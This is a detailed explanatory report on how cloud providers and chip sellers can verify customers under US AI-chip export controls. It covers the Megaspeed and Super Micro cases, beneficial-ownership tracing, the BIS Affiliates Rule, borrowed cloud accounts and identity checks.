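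A provider can compare the price of the contract with the customer's financial accounts. Renting 758 H100s, enough to bring a restricted company above the US threshold, would cost about $13.3 million a year at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. If a company with annual revenue of $500,000 wants to sign that contract, the provider should ask where the money will come from. There may be a good explanation, such as a recent investment round, and the customer can usually document it.

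This comparison takes an analyst a few hours, and published accounts can be more than a year old. It also flags many of the companies a provider most wants as customers, because a successful AI start-up may need a lot of compute before it has any revenue. Neoclouds are just as hard to judge by their growth. A supplier that refused every young company with a huge order would have turned away CoreWeave, one of the industry's biggest buyers. It is best to treat an implausible order as a reason to find out who is paying and who will use the chips.

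### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, buys Nvidia chips and sells access to them. Its case therefore concerns how a supplier checks a provider, and is only indirect evidence of how a provider checks its renters. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of breaching chip export restrictions. Singapore police confirmed in October 2025 that they were looking into "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". According to International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International*, the allegations remain unproven and no charges against the company have been made public.

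Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Reporters later tried to contact the business through the addresses, telephone numbers and directors connected to it, but several of these attempts failed.

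The clearest example is the registered address of Swiftdata, which owns all of Megaspeed's shares. In April 2026, Swiftdata moved the address from an office building to a unit in a business complex called Midview City. When The Straits Times visited on 11 November, neighbours said an interior design firm occupied the unit. The firm's co-founder said it had been the only occupant for more than four years and that somebody must have used its address "as a virtual address without our knowledge". The complex's manager would not discuss Swiftdata's tenancy, citing data protection law.

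There may be an innocent explanation. The register lists the same company secretary for Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the design firm, and a secretary who files papers for many companies could have entered one client's address for another client by mistake. Even so, official letters to Swiftdata would go to people who say they have never heard of it. A supplier that checked the register in 2023 would have found a different address. Asking the occupants would have revealed the problem only after April 2026, when Megaspeed had already imported billions of dollars' worth of chips.

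Megaspeed's headquarters is in an office tower in Singapore's business district. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* says that two newspapers sent reporters there in late 2025. One found the door locked, and the other found two people at work. Megaspeed's LinkedIn profile lists 201 to 500 employees, up from two to ten three years earlier. Most of them could work in data centres elsewhere, so the visits do not disprove the figure, but a supplier that found the office in this state would have had reason to ask where the staff were. Nobody has reported how many people worked there in 2023 or 2024, when a supplier would have been making its first checks.

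A phone call was enough to reveal a problem with the number on Megaspeed's website. When the news agency AFP called it, the person who answered did not know the company and said it was a residential line, according to International Business Times Australia.

Australian corporate filings name a newspaper vendor as director of a Megaspeed subsidiary. CBS News reports that his newsstand is more than 400 miles from the subsidiary's address in Sydney, and that a relative told Australia's ABC News the vendor had never heard of Megaspeed. The address is on a floor with forty other businesses, in a building where space can cost as little as $17 a day. Once the company filed the director's name, a supplier could have found it and contacted him without going through Megaspeed. But Nvidia would have had little reason to check the Australian filings unless the subsidiary was a party to its sales.

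In October 2025, The Straits Times visited the registered home of Megaspeed's sole director, who is also the sole director of Swiftdata. A family member said that he no longer lived there and was believed to be in China. His absence left suppliers with no director of either company to question.

Megaspeed's accounts contained the earliest warning that a supplier could have acted on. Its assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion, so they financed nearly all of its growth. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), drawing on the business filings, adds that Megaspeed lost $20 million after tax in 2024. Its equity in 2023 was only about $10 million, so unless the owner put in more, Megaspeed ended 2024 owing more than it owned.

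Megaspeed's 2024 accounts can only have been published after the year ended, but Nvidia did not need to wait for them. It knew the size of the orders as they came in and could have asked for the 2023 accounts. The $4.6 billion of imports was about 140 times Megaspeed's total assets in 2023. The company's auditors gave clean opinions in recent years, but those opinions covered whether the accounts were fair and did not address who uses the chips.

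| What reporters found | Check that would catch it | When it became discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Design firm at the parent's registered address | Repeat the register check and ask the occupants | April 2026 |
| Near-empty headquarters | Visit on a working day | By late 2025, possibly earlier |
| Website number reaches a home | Call it | When the number went online |
| Newspaper vendor as a subsidiary's director | Contact the director independently | When the company filed his name |
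| Sole director gone from his registered home | Write to or visit the address | By October 2025 |
| Assets up from $33 million to $3 billion | Compare orders with the last accounts | During 2024, from the orders |

BIS issued its guidance in May 2025, too late for the purchases of 2024, and one of its tests would not have flagged Megaspeed anyway. That test covers companies incorporated after October 2022, and Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015. But until March 2023 it was called 7Road International and belonged to a Chinese games company, and Swiftdata did not exist until October 2023. A check of the incorporation date alone would not have shown that the company's name, owner and business had all changed within a year.

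Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement of 23 December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it repeatedly over the previous six months and that there was "no evidence of any violations". International Business Times Australia attributes that conclusion to the inspectors, but CBS News quotes the passage as Megaspeed's own statement. *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China*, a Deutsche Welle report republished by ABP Live, reports that Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own inquiry had found no diverted chips. Nvidia also said that it had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times and that the company was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

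Nvidia's findings and the reporters' can both be correct. An inspector who counts chips in a Malaysian data centre can establish that they have not gone to China, even if the company's headquarters in Singapore is deserted. The deserted headquarters does mean that Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of chips to a company whose responsible people would be hard to find if something went wrong, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

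The most useful question to ask Megaspeed was probably who its users were. ABP Live cites Financial Times reporting that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in June 2024 and has remained its largest client. A company with no Chinese shareholders can still have a Chinese lender and a Chinese main customer. Most of the industry thought at the time that such rentals were lawful. But the red flags of May 2025 included a cloud provider being unable to affirm that its users were headquartered outside China, and Megaspeed could not truthfully have affirmed that while it served Alibaba.

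### Why a shared address is weak evidence

The Megaspeed reporting makes shared addresses look more sinister than they usually are. The forty other businesses on that floor in Sydney presumably include many ordinary small companies, and a start-up whose staff work from home still needs a registered address. The legal requirements for a registered office may also be minimal. Singapore requires every local company to have one that can receive communications and notices, but on 20 October 2026 it dropped the rule that the office must be open to the public for at least three hours each business day, according to The Straits Times. Finding a registered office there locked is therefore weaker evidence against a company than it was before.

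The evidence is even weaker because fronts are rare. Suppose 10,000 companies apply to a provider and 20 of them are fronts. An address check that flags 80% of the fronts and 5% of the other companies would catch 16 fronts, but it would also flag 499 of the 9,980 legitimate applicants.

| Hypothetical applicants | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate companies | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
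| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

Only 16 of the 515 flagged applicants, or about 3%, are fronts. A flagged applicant is still about 15 times as likely to be a front as the average applicant. But a provider that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 31 legitimate customers for each front it stopped, and would still accept four fronts.

Following up all 515 flags is affordable if each check is short. BIS puts the cost of 20 minutes' work at $39, so a second look at every flag would cost about $20,000. Sending somebody to each address for half a day, at BIS's hourly rate of $118, would cost about $243,000 before travel, or roughly $15,000 for each front among the 515.

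Suppose the provider instead telephones the flagged companies on numbers it has found independently, and that this second check has the same error rates. It would flag about 13 of the 16 fronts and 25 of the 499 other companies, so about a third of the companies that fail both checks would be fronts. That estimate is probably too high, because companies that fail one check tend to fail the other. For example, a two-person start-up with a virtual office is also unlikely to have a listed telephone number. If the second check flagged 20% of the legitimate companies that had failed the first, about 100 legitimate companies would fail both, and fronts would make up only 11% of the companies that did. Requiring a company to fail both checks also lets more fronts through, about 7 of the 20, compared with 4 for the address check alone.

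A provider would get fewer false alarms by checking only applicants who want large amounts of compute. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 applicants do, including all 20 fronts. The same address check would flag 16 fronts and 9 legitimate companies, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged companies would be fronts. With only 25 companies to investigate, the provider could read leases, call directors and visit offices. This approach suits export controls, which concern customers that rent hundreds of chips, but it would be little help against hackers.

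The rates in this example are invented. BIS's 2024 draft would have given officials some real figures by requiring providers to count the customers they could not verify each year and record how they resolved each case. The draft also called for a way to correct the error when legitimate customers fail verification. With error rates like these, the provider would need it for hundreds of companies a year.

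## Tracing who owns and controls the customer

A company with a real office and a working telephone can still belong to somebody the provider may not serve without a licence. To find out who owns a customer, the provider traces its shares through any companies that hold them until it reaches people, who are called the beneficial owners. The highest company in the chain is the ultimate parent, and the location of its headquarters can make the customer a restricted company.

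### From the shareholder list to the owner

The provider starts by identifying the customer's shareholders. Singapore's company register sells a list of them to anyone, but in many other places the provider has to ask the customer for it. If a shareholder is another company, the provider repeats the search in that company's home country. It continues until it reaches individuals, a government, or a listed company that no single shareholder dominates. Each step can involve a different register, in a different language, with its own rules about what outsiders may see.

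Even a complete list of shareholders may not reveal who makes the decisions. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, but those shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the company. A contract can also give control to someone with few or no shares, for example by letting an investor appoint the directors or letting a lender demand its money back at any time.

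A provider can look for this kind of control by checking what other companies the directors run. This can reveal links that the shareholdings may not show, such as a director who also manages a Chinese technology company, but professional directors who sit on dozens of boards will produce many meaningless links. The accounts show how much the company has borrowed, and in Britain and Singapore a public register of charges also lists lenders that have taken security over its assets. Unsecured loans are harder to trace because the accounts may give only a total. Old filings give former names and shareholders, so a provider could have used them to find Megaspeed's previous Chinese owner.

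The provider must also work out where the parent has its headquarters, which is often not where it is incorporated. Alibaba's holding company, for example, is a Cayman Islands company whose managers work mainly in Hangzhou. A register records the place of incorporation, so to find the headquarters the provider has to check where senior managers work, using annual reports, stock-exchange filings and the company's own statements.

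### One company, three standards

A hypothetical Singapore company wants to rent AI chips in Malaysia. A Chinese technology company owns 40% of it, provides most of its funding through loans and appoints its only director. Three Singaporeans own 20% each.

The remote-access rule requires a licence to provide compute to restricted companies. The customer is headquartered in Singapore, so whether it is restricted depends on whether the Chinese company is its ultimate parent. An owner with a 60% stake would plainly be the ultimate parent, but the test does not seem to set a percentage, so a 40% stake is a difficult case.

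The Chinese company's published accounts may show whether it controls the customer, because international accounting standards require a company to include in its group accounts any business it controls, even without a majority of the shares. If the accounts include the customer, the Chinese company could hardly deny being its parent. If they don't, much depends on who has the right to appoint the director. If the three Singaporeans can outvote the Chinese company and replace the director, its control is weaker than it appears. But a shareholders' agreement may prevent them from doing so, in which case the Chinese company controls the board. Singapore's register does not normally include such agreements, so the provider would have to ask for a copy.

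Lawyers also describe the test differently. National Law Review and WilmerHale describe it in terms of a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies "owned or controlled" from China, which would probably make the Singapore company restricted. The narrower test, based on headquarters and ultimate parent, is probably right, and Jones Day may have merged the licence requirement with a separate question about customers' owners. A cautious operator would still treat the Singapore company as restricted, because the Chinese company chooses the Singapore company's only director and could cut off its funding.

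That separate question, which chip sellers must ask about a data centre's customers, is much broader. It covers "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located or headquartered in the restricted places, according to National Law Review. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the phrase with "any" in front. The answer for the Singapore company is yes, and the 40% stake is enough without the loan or the director. If "any" means what it appears to mean, the answer would also be yes for a company in which one Shanghai resident held 1%.

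A "yes" gives the seller a reason to find out who the ultimate parent is, but does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. BIS said it wanted to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", which can remove a Chinese parent on paper while leaving a smaller stake or some other form of control. If the data centre cannot answer, the seller may have more trouble than with a "yes", because BIS then presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

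The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) introduced the third standard, the Affiliates Rule. It builds on the Entity List, BIS's list of companies it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Before the rule, a listing did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. The rule automatically extends the same restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS applied the same approach to its list of military end users and to some parties under Treasury sanctions.

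The Affiliates Rule applies only if companies on these lists together own at least 50% of the customer. A Chinese owner that is not listed does not trigger the rule, however many shares it holds. Even if the Chinese company in the example were listed, its 40% would be too little. The loan and the power to appoint the director do not count towards the 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule "turns on ownership, not control". If the Chinese company were listed and a second listed company bought 10% from one of the Singaporeans, the total would reach 50% and the rule would apply.

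In BIS's own example of indirect ownership, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, and C owns 50% of company D. Multiplying the percentages gives A and B an economic share of only 25% in D. D is still restricted, because A and B together own half of C, so BIS treats C as if it were listed, and C owns half of D. Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025) notes that the restrictions pass only downward, so a listed subsidiary does not bring its parent within the rule.

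The table shows how the results change with the size of the Chinese stake, assuming the Chinese investor has no parent of its own and the Affiliates Rule is in force.

| Chinese stake in the Singapore company | Chinese ultimate parent? | Any Chinese ownership or control? | Affiliates Rule applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, with no loan or say over directors | No | Yes | No |
| 40%, with the loan and the director | Arguable | Yes | No |
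| The same, plus 10% held by another company, both listed | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, owner not listed | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60%, owner listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Affiliates Rule covers exports of goods, software and technology, so it would affect a firm that sells servers to the Singapore company more directly than one that rents chips to it.

### The Affiliates Rule is suspended

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026. On that day, BIS published an extension of the suspension through 10 January 2027 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). BIS did not change or repeal the rule, so it will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

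The timing has more to do with trade than with any problem BIS found in the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth export restrictions, and that the new end date matches that of the extended trade truce.

Crowell & Moring also advises that Red Flag 29, which BIS created through the Affiliates Rule, still applies despite the rule's suspension. Under Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a listed party owns some of a foreign company must determine how much. If it cannot, it needs a licence or an exception before shipping. The advice is doubtful because the suspension covers the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. An exporter that finds a listed shareholder would still be wise to ask how large the stake is, because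 BIS's older guidance on red flags remains in force.

If the rule returns, exporters will be strictly liable under it, so an honest mistake about ownership will be no defence. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters cannot comply without tracing foreign customers up to their ultimate beneficial owners. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that BIS has not explained how much checking it expects when nothing looks wrong, or how it will decide a licence application if it cannot determine the ownership either.

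### Where the trace breaks

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, describes a case in which tracing the customer failed. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, together they had about three times the computing power that now triggers a licence requirement.

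The developer had first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing end users more strictly. Late in 2024, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. The Journal found a registry document that listed three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

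The developer remains unnamed, and much of the account comes from people involved in the work. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report, according to an AFP story in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The rental was also not clearly illegal. Five months later, a data-centre operator in Singapore called such arrangements "all legally compliant" in The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). BIS now disputes this claim for data centres with a majority Chinese tenant.

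A supplier that looked up the Malaysian company would probably not have been able to trace its ownership past the offshore parent. But the data centre already knew who the customer was, and had itself suggested the new company. Suppliers that rely on a data centre's customer checks should therefore ask who used the servers before the current tenant and why the name on the contract changed.

The three directors may have been nominees, though Huang and Lin do not say so. A nominee director appears in the register but acts for someone else. Common signs of a nominee are appointments at many unrelated companies, a correspondence address at a company-services firm and no experience in the company's line of business. None of these proves deception. Singapore and Malaysia both require a company to have at least one director who lives in the country, so foreign businesses often pay a local resident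 to serve as one. The provider should ask who instructs the director and who can sign for the company's bank account.

Newly formed holding companies are hard to trace because they have no history. BIS wrote in the Affiliates Rule that companies on the Entity List could create new foreign companies to deceive exporters, and that it often had to publish further rules to list the new companies. Filings may show that a customer was formed only weeks before the contract, has little share capital, and has a parent in a place where shareholder lists are private. A legitimate new joint venture can look the same, but its investors can usually produce their agreement and proof that they paid for their shares.

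In a spin-off, a parent company sells or gives away one of its businesses. The filings may show a transfer of shares and a new name while the directors, lender and main customer stay the same. The former parent may still be in control if it lent the buyer the purchase price or has a right to buy the company back. Managers can also stay on after an ordinary sale, so the provider needs to see the sale agreement before deciding who controls the company.

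### What company registers can support

BIS acknowledged "limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions" when it introduced the Affiliates Rule. Ownership registers differ in what information they collect, what outsiders can see, and whether anyone checks it.

| Register | Who can see beneficial owners | Who checks directors' identities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Anyone, usually for holdings above 25% | Companies House or an authorised agent |
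| United States | Federal authorities, for the few companies that report | Usually nobody |
| Singapore | Authorities only, though shareholders are public | The national digital identity system or a filing agent |
| European Union | Authorities and people with a legitimate interest; anyone in some countries | Varies by country |
| British Virgin Islands | Mainly authorities | The company's licensed agent |

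Britain's register has improved the most. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and the people who control companies have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the UK registrar. Existing directors had to follow over the next twelve months. This makes it harder to register someone as a director without their knowledge. It does much less against nominees, who can truthfully prove their own identity. The public list of controllers also has gaps. It may omit a foreign parent with no majority shareholder of its own, so the provider should read the ordinary shareholder list as well.

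In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have made most small companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury Department's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, in a database closed to the public. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States. A New York law on limited liability companies took effect on 1 January 2026, but it appears to cover only companies formed abroad, and its records are not public either. When the US government demands that a data centre in Malaysia trace who owns a customer, the data centre may therefore find this harder for a Delaware company than for a London one.

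Since June 2025, companies in Singapore have had to tell the registrar which directors are nominees and whom they act for. The public can see that a director is a nominee but not whom the director acts for. In the worked example, the register would show the 40% stake and might mark the director as a nominee, but it would not show the shareholders' agreement.

Providers will usually have to get the rest from the customer. For a large contract, a provider can ask for an ownership chart with percentages, the shareholder records behind it, and any agreements about loans or the appointment of directors. It can then compare the chart with whatever the registers publish. The customer could still lie, but a signed false statement gives the provider grounds to end the contract and gives investigators a document to use. The contract should also require the customer to report changes of ownership, since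 a later sale would make the chart out of date.

### Foreign businesses with Chinese parents

The ultimate-parent test covers many companies that are not hiding anything. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore and San Jose, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, partly for research and partly to serve customers around the world. A subsidiary that employs Singaporeans to answer Indonesian customers' questions needs computing power for ordinary business. Above the threshold, its provider still needs a licence that a Singaporean competitor's provider would not.

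The broad question about "any" Chinese ownership could affect still more companies. A 5% stake held by a Chinese venture fund does not make a start-up a restricted company, but a data centre has to tell its chip supplier about the stake. Some data centres will find it easier to turn the start-up away than to explain why it is allowed.

The argument for the ultimate-parent test is that a parent can tell its subsidiary what to do with the results. Huang and Lin report that the Chinese engineers came home from Malaysia with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the parameters of the model they had trained. The developer got what it had rented the chips for even though they never left Malaysia. A subsidiary with a genuine foreign business could just as easily send a model to its parent over the internet. BIS can also license legitimate operations. Data centres that already supply restricted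 companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain BIS licences if they wish to continue.

This argument is strong for training, because a trained model can be copied and used anywhere. It is weaker for running a model for customers abroad, because answering an Indonesian customer's question uses computing power without giving the parent a new model. BIS accepted a similar distinction when it excluded commercial recommender systems. A broader exclusion for serving foreign customers would spare more legitimate business but be just as hard to enforce.

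## Detecting borrowed accounts, identities and equipment

A provider can find a company in the register, telephone its director and trace its owners, and still be dealing with somebody who has no connection with it. The customer may be using a borrowed asset, meaning an account, identity, premises or machine that belongs to someone else. The true owner may have lent it, sold it or had it stolen. Comparing the customer's form with the records usually reveals nothing wrong, because the records accurately describe the true owner. Providers tend to discover the problem later, when the customer's behaviour no longer fits the owner's profile or the owner complains.

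### Cloud accounts and payment cards

A thief who gets into an established cloud account avoids the sign-up check. The provider verified the account's owner long ago, and it sees the right password and a payment method that has always worked. The owner often learns of the theft from the bill. The provider can notice sooner if someone logs in from a new country, changes the contact email and orders types of server the owner has never used.

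An account that somebody opened in their own name and then sold or lent is harder to detect than one opened with a stolen identity, because there is no victim to complain. The provider's best chance of finding one is to compare its accounts with one another. If three supposedly unrelated customers share a payment card or log in from the same laptop, the provider has reason to call them, although they may all be clients of one IT contractor.

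A stolen card works until the cardholder notices the charge. The bank may then take weeks to reverse it, and by then the person who used the card has finished with the servers. A provider can reduce this risk by having the bank ask the cardholder to approve the payment, usually in the bank's app.

| What the customer borrowed | Why it passes at sign-up | What may expose it later |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | The provider has already verified the owner | New login country, unusual orders, owner disputes the bill |
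| Bought or lent account | The person who opened it gave true details | Card, device or contact details shared with other accounts |
| Stolen payment card | The bank approves the charge | Cardholder disputes the payment |

Criminals have used such accounts on a large scale. *Infrastructure Laundering*, a January 2025 report by the cybersecurity company Silent Push, describes how a business called FUNNULL obtained servers from the biggest clouds. FUNNULL ran a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that deliver web pages to visitors quickly. Its clients included fake investment platforms and sites imitating well-known shops. Silent Push counted more than 1,200 internet addresses that FUNNULL had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In December 2024, Amazon and Microsoft owned nearly 40% of the addresses in the network.

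Some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, shelter criminals by ignoring complaints, but other businesses can block all traffic from such a host without losing much. Hardly any can do the same with Amazon. FUNNULL used addresses at Amazon and Microsoft. According to Silent Push, both companies kept shutting these addresses down, most within a few weeks and some within days, but FUNNULL kept acquiring new ones. Silent Push thinks FUNNULL used "IP mules", people who set up or acquire accounts and rent addresses without revealing who the addresses are for.

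FUNNULL's use of domain names exposed its network. A website's name can point to a second name, which points to a third, and so on until the chain reaches a server's address. FUNNULL sent its clients' sites through the same few intermediate names, so anyone who knew those names could look up all the rented addresses behind them. Silent Push asks why the cloud providers did not do this themselves, but concedes that watching for those names was the only way to connect the accounts, apart from shared payment or contact details and whatever Amazon's and Microsoft's internal tools show.

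Silent Push could not see how FUNNULL got the accounts and wrote only of "indications" of fraud. Amazon's reply, which Silent Push printed in full, is better evidence because it refers to "fraudulently-acquired accounts". Amazon says that it had begun suspending them before it saw the report and that FUNNULL never paid for what it used. It denies that it ignored or profited from the activity. Silent Push sells data for detecting networks like this one, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but both companies agree that the accounts existed and that Amazon had to keep closing them.

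The US Treasury sanctioned FUNNULL in May 2025, and the FBI issued a warning about it, according to Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning*. But screening new customers against sanctions lists would not detect FUNNULL if its next account were in a stranger's name.

FUNNULL's case is a better guide to hackers and fraudsters than to companies seeking AI chips. A web page needs only a small server, and losing it after two weeks does the criminal little harm. A long training run needs hundreds of chips in one place, and the large clouds usually limit how many a new account can start without speaking to staff. A stolen account belonging to a genuine AI company would get around that limit, but its owner would probably soon notice a bill for hundreds of chips.

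### Documents and faces

To stop people signing up in a stranger's name, a provider can ask applicants to photograph a passport or identity card and take a selfie for comparison with the photograph on the document. Software looks for signs that the document has been altered, and a liveness check tries to establish that the camera is facing a living person, not a mask or a picture on a screen.

Most modern passports also contain a chip that stores the holder's name and photograph, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip, and changing the name or photograph would invalidate the signature, so the chip's data is much harder to forge than a picture of the printed page. Many other identity documents have no such chip.

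The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs independent tests of face recognition software. With good photographs, the best programs fail to match two pictures of the same person less than 1% of the time, at a setting where they wrongly match about one pair of strangers in a million. A failure rate of 1% would send 100 of every 10,000 genuine customers to staff for a second check. The rate for strangers understates the risk, because a person with a choice of stolen passports can pick one whose owner looks similar. NIST also reported in 2019 that many programs wrongly matched people from some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others, which matters to a provider with customers worldwide.

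Liveness checks have done worse. In 2023, NIST published tests of 82 programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of deception, ranging from lifelike masks to a photograph held up to the camera. Some programs were good at catching two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. The programs worked from ordinary pictures and video, so a product that asks the applicant to turn their head may do better. But the test is three years old, and software for imitating faces has improved a great deal since. The test also did not cover fake video that reaches the provider's software without passing through a camera.

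None of this helps against a person who willingly lends their identity. The lender shows a genuine passport, passes the face check and then hands over the account password. Better face software would not prevent this, because the lender is who they claim to be.

A US Department of Justice indictment illustrates how effective borrowed real identities can be, though it concerns hiring rather than cloud rental. Prosecutors allege that overseas IT workers used the identities of more than 60 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, and that the scheme caused false information to reach the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. That is an average of roughly five employers per identity. Each employer saw one plausible applicant, and only somebody who could compare the employers' records would have noticed one person with several jobs. The scheme also created false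 tax liabilities for more than 35 of the Americans. An unexpected tax demand can alert the owner of an identity to its misuse, but it may arrive a year after the misuse.

A cloud provider can look for a lent identity by repeating the face check when a customer places an unusually large order. If the person who lent the identity is no longer available, the customer can't pass. A video call also helps, because someone who has only lent their name will struggle to explain why the project needs 500 chips. Both checks cost little compared with the value of a large contract. But a legitimate company may fail them too, since its verified contact may be a finance director or a junior employee who has never used a server. The provider should let the company bring in an engineer to answer, and then confirm separately that the engineer works there.

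### The Super Micro prosecution

Customers can mislead sellers of physical chips about machines as well as people. The leading example is a US prosecution of three people associated with the server maker Super Micro. The case concerns the diversion of hardware to China, not the rental of compute, but it is unusually informative about how inspections can fail.

The US Department of Justice's March 2026 statement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in South-East Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about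 $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors with "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas. They say the defendants set out thousands of these where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, including for Super Micro's own audit in August 2025, and reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes, using a hair dryer to loosen the glue.

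*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which cites the indictment in detail, says that Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers. KION, a Californian television station, quotes an allegation that one auditor received photographs and videos of the replicas while he was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1.

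If the indictment is right, the compliance staff reacted to the scheme's most obvious warning sign, a customer whose orders were growing very fast, but more senior people who stood to gain from the sales overruled them. A comment in Fortune (2026) that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme is therefore a little unfair. A supplier can guard against such overruling by giving the power to lift a hold to someone outside the sales department, and by not letting its salespeople or the customer choose the auditors.

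The size of the orders would also have made the story fairly easy to check. At a hypothetical $300,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. Each could draw around 10 kilowatts when busy, for a total of 83 megawatts. CoreWeave's data centres average about 20 megawatts of active power each, so Company-1 would have needed roughly four sites of that size. A supplier could have asked where the sites were and phoned the landlords, on numbers it had found itself, to confirm that Company-1 was a tenant. This would expose a false lease even if the document looked genuine.

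A court has not tested most of these allegations. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or anything against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Tom's Hardware expected Liaw's trial to begin on 2 November, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says the court moved it to March 2027, though this comes from a small business site.

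Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company too. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. The Justice Department's statement names neither Alibaba nor the Thai company.

### What an inspector can test

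Another US case allegedly involved real chips with false labels, rather than a replica with a real server's label. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors charged a New York man, Fanyue Gong, with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the work at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Prosecutors charged a second man, Benlin Yuan, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. The cases against both men were still pending at the time of the report.

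An inspector therefore has to identify the machine without relying on its label. An Nvidia data-centre chip stores an identifier that software can read when the server is on, and recent models can also use a secret key built into the chip to respond to a challenge. The inspector can compare the results with the seller's shipping records, while a non-working replica cannot produce any results.

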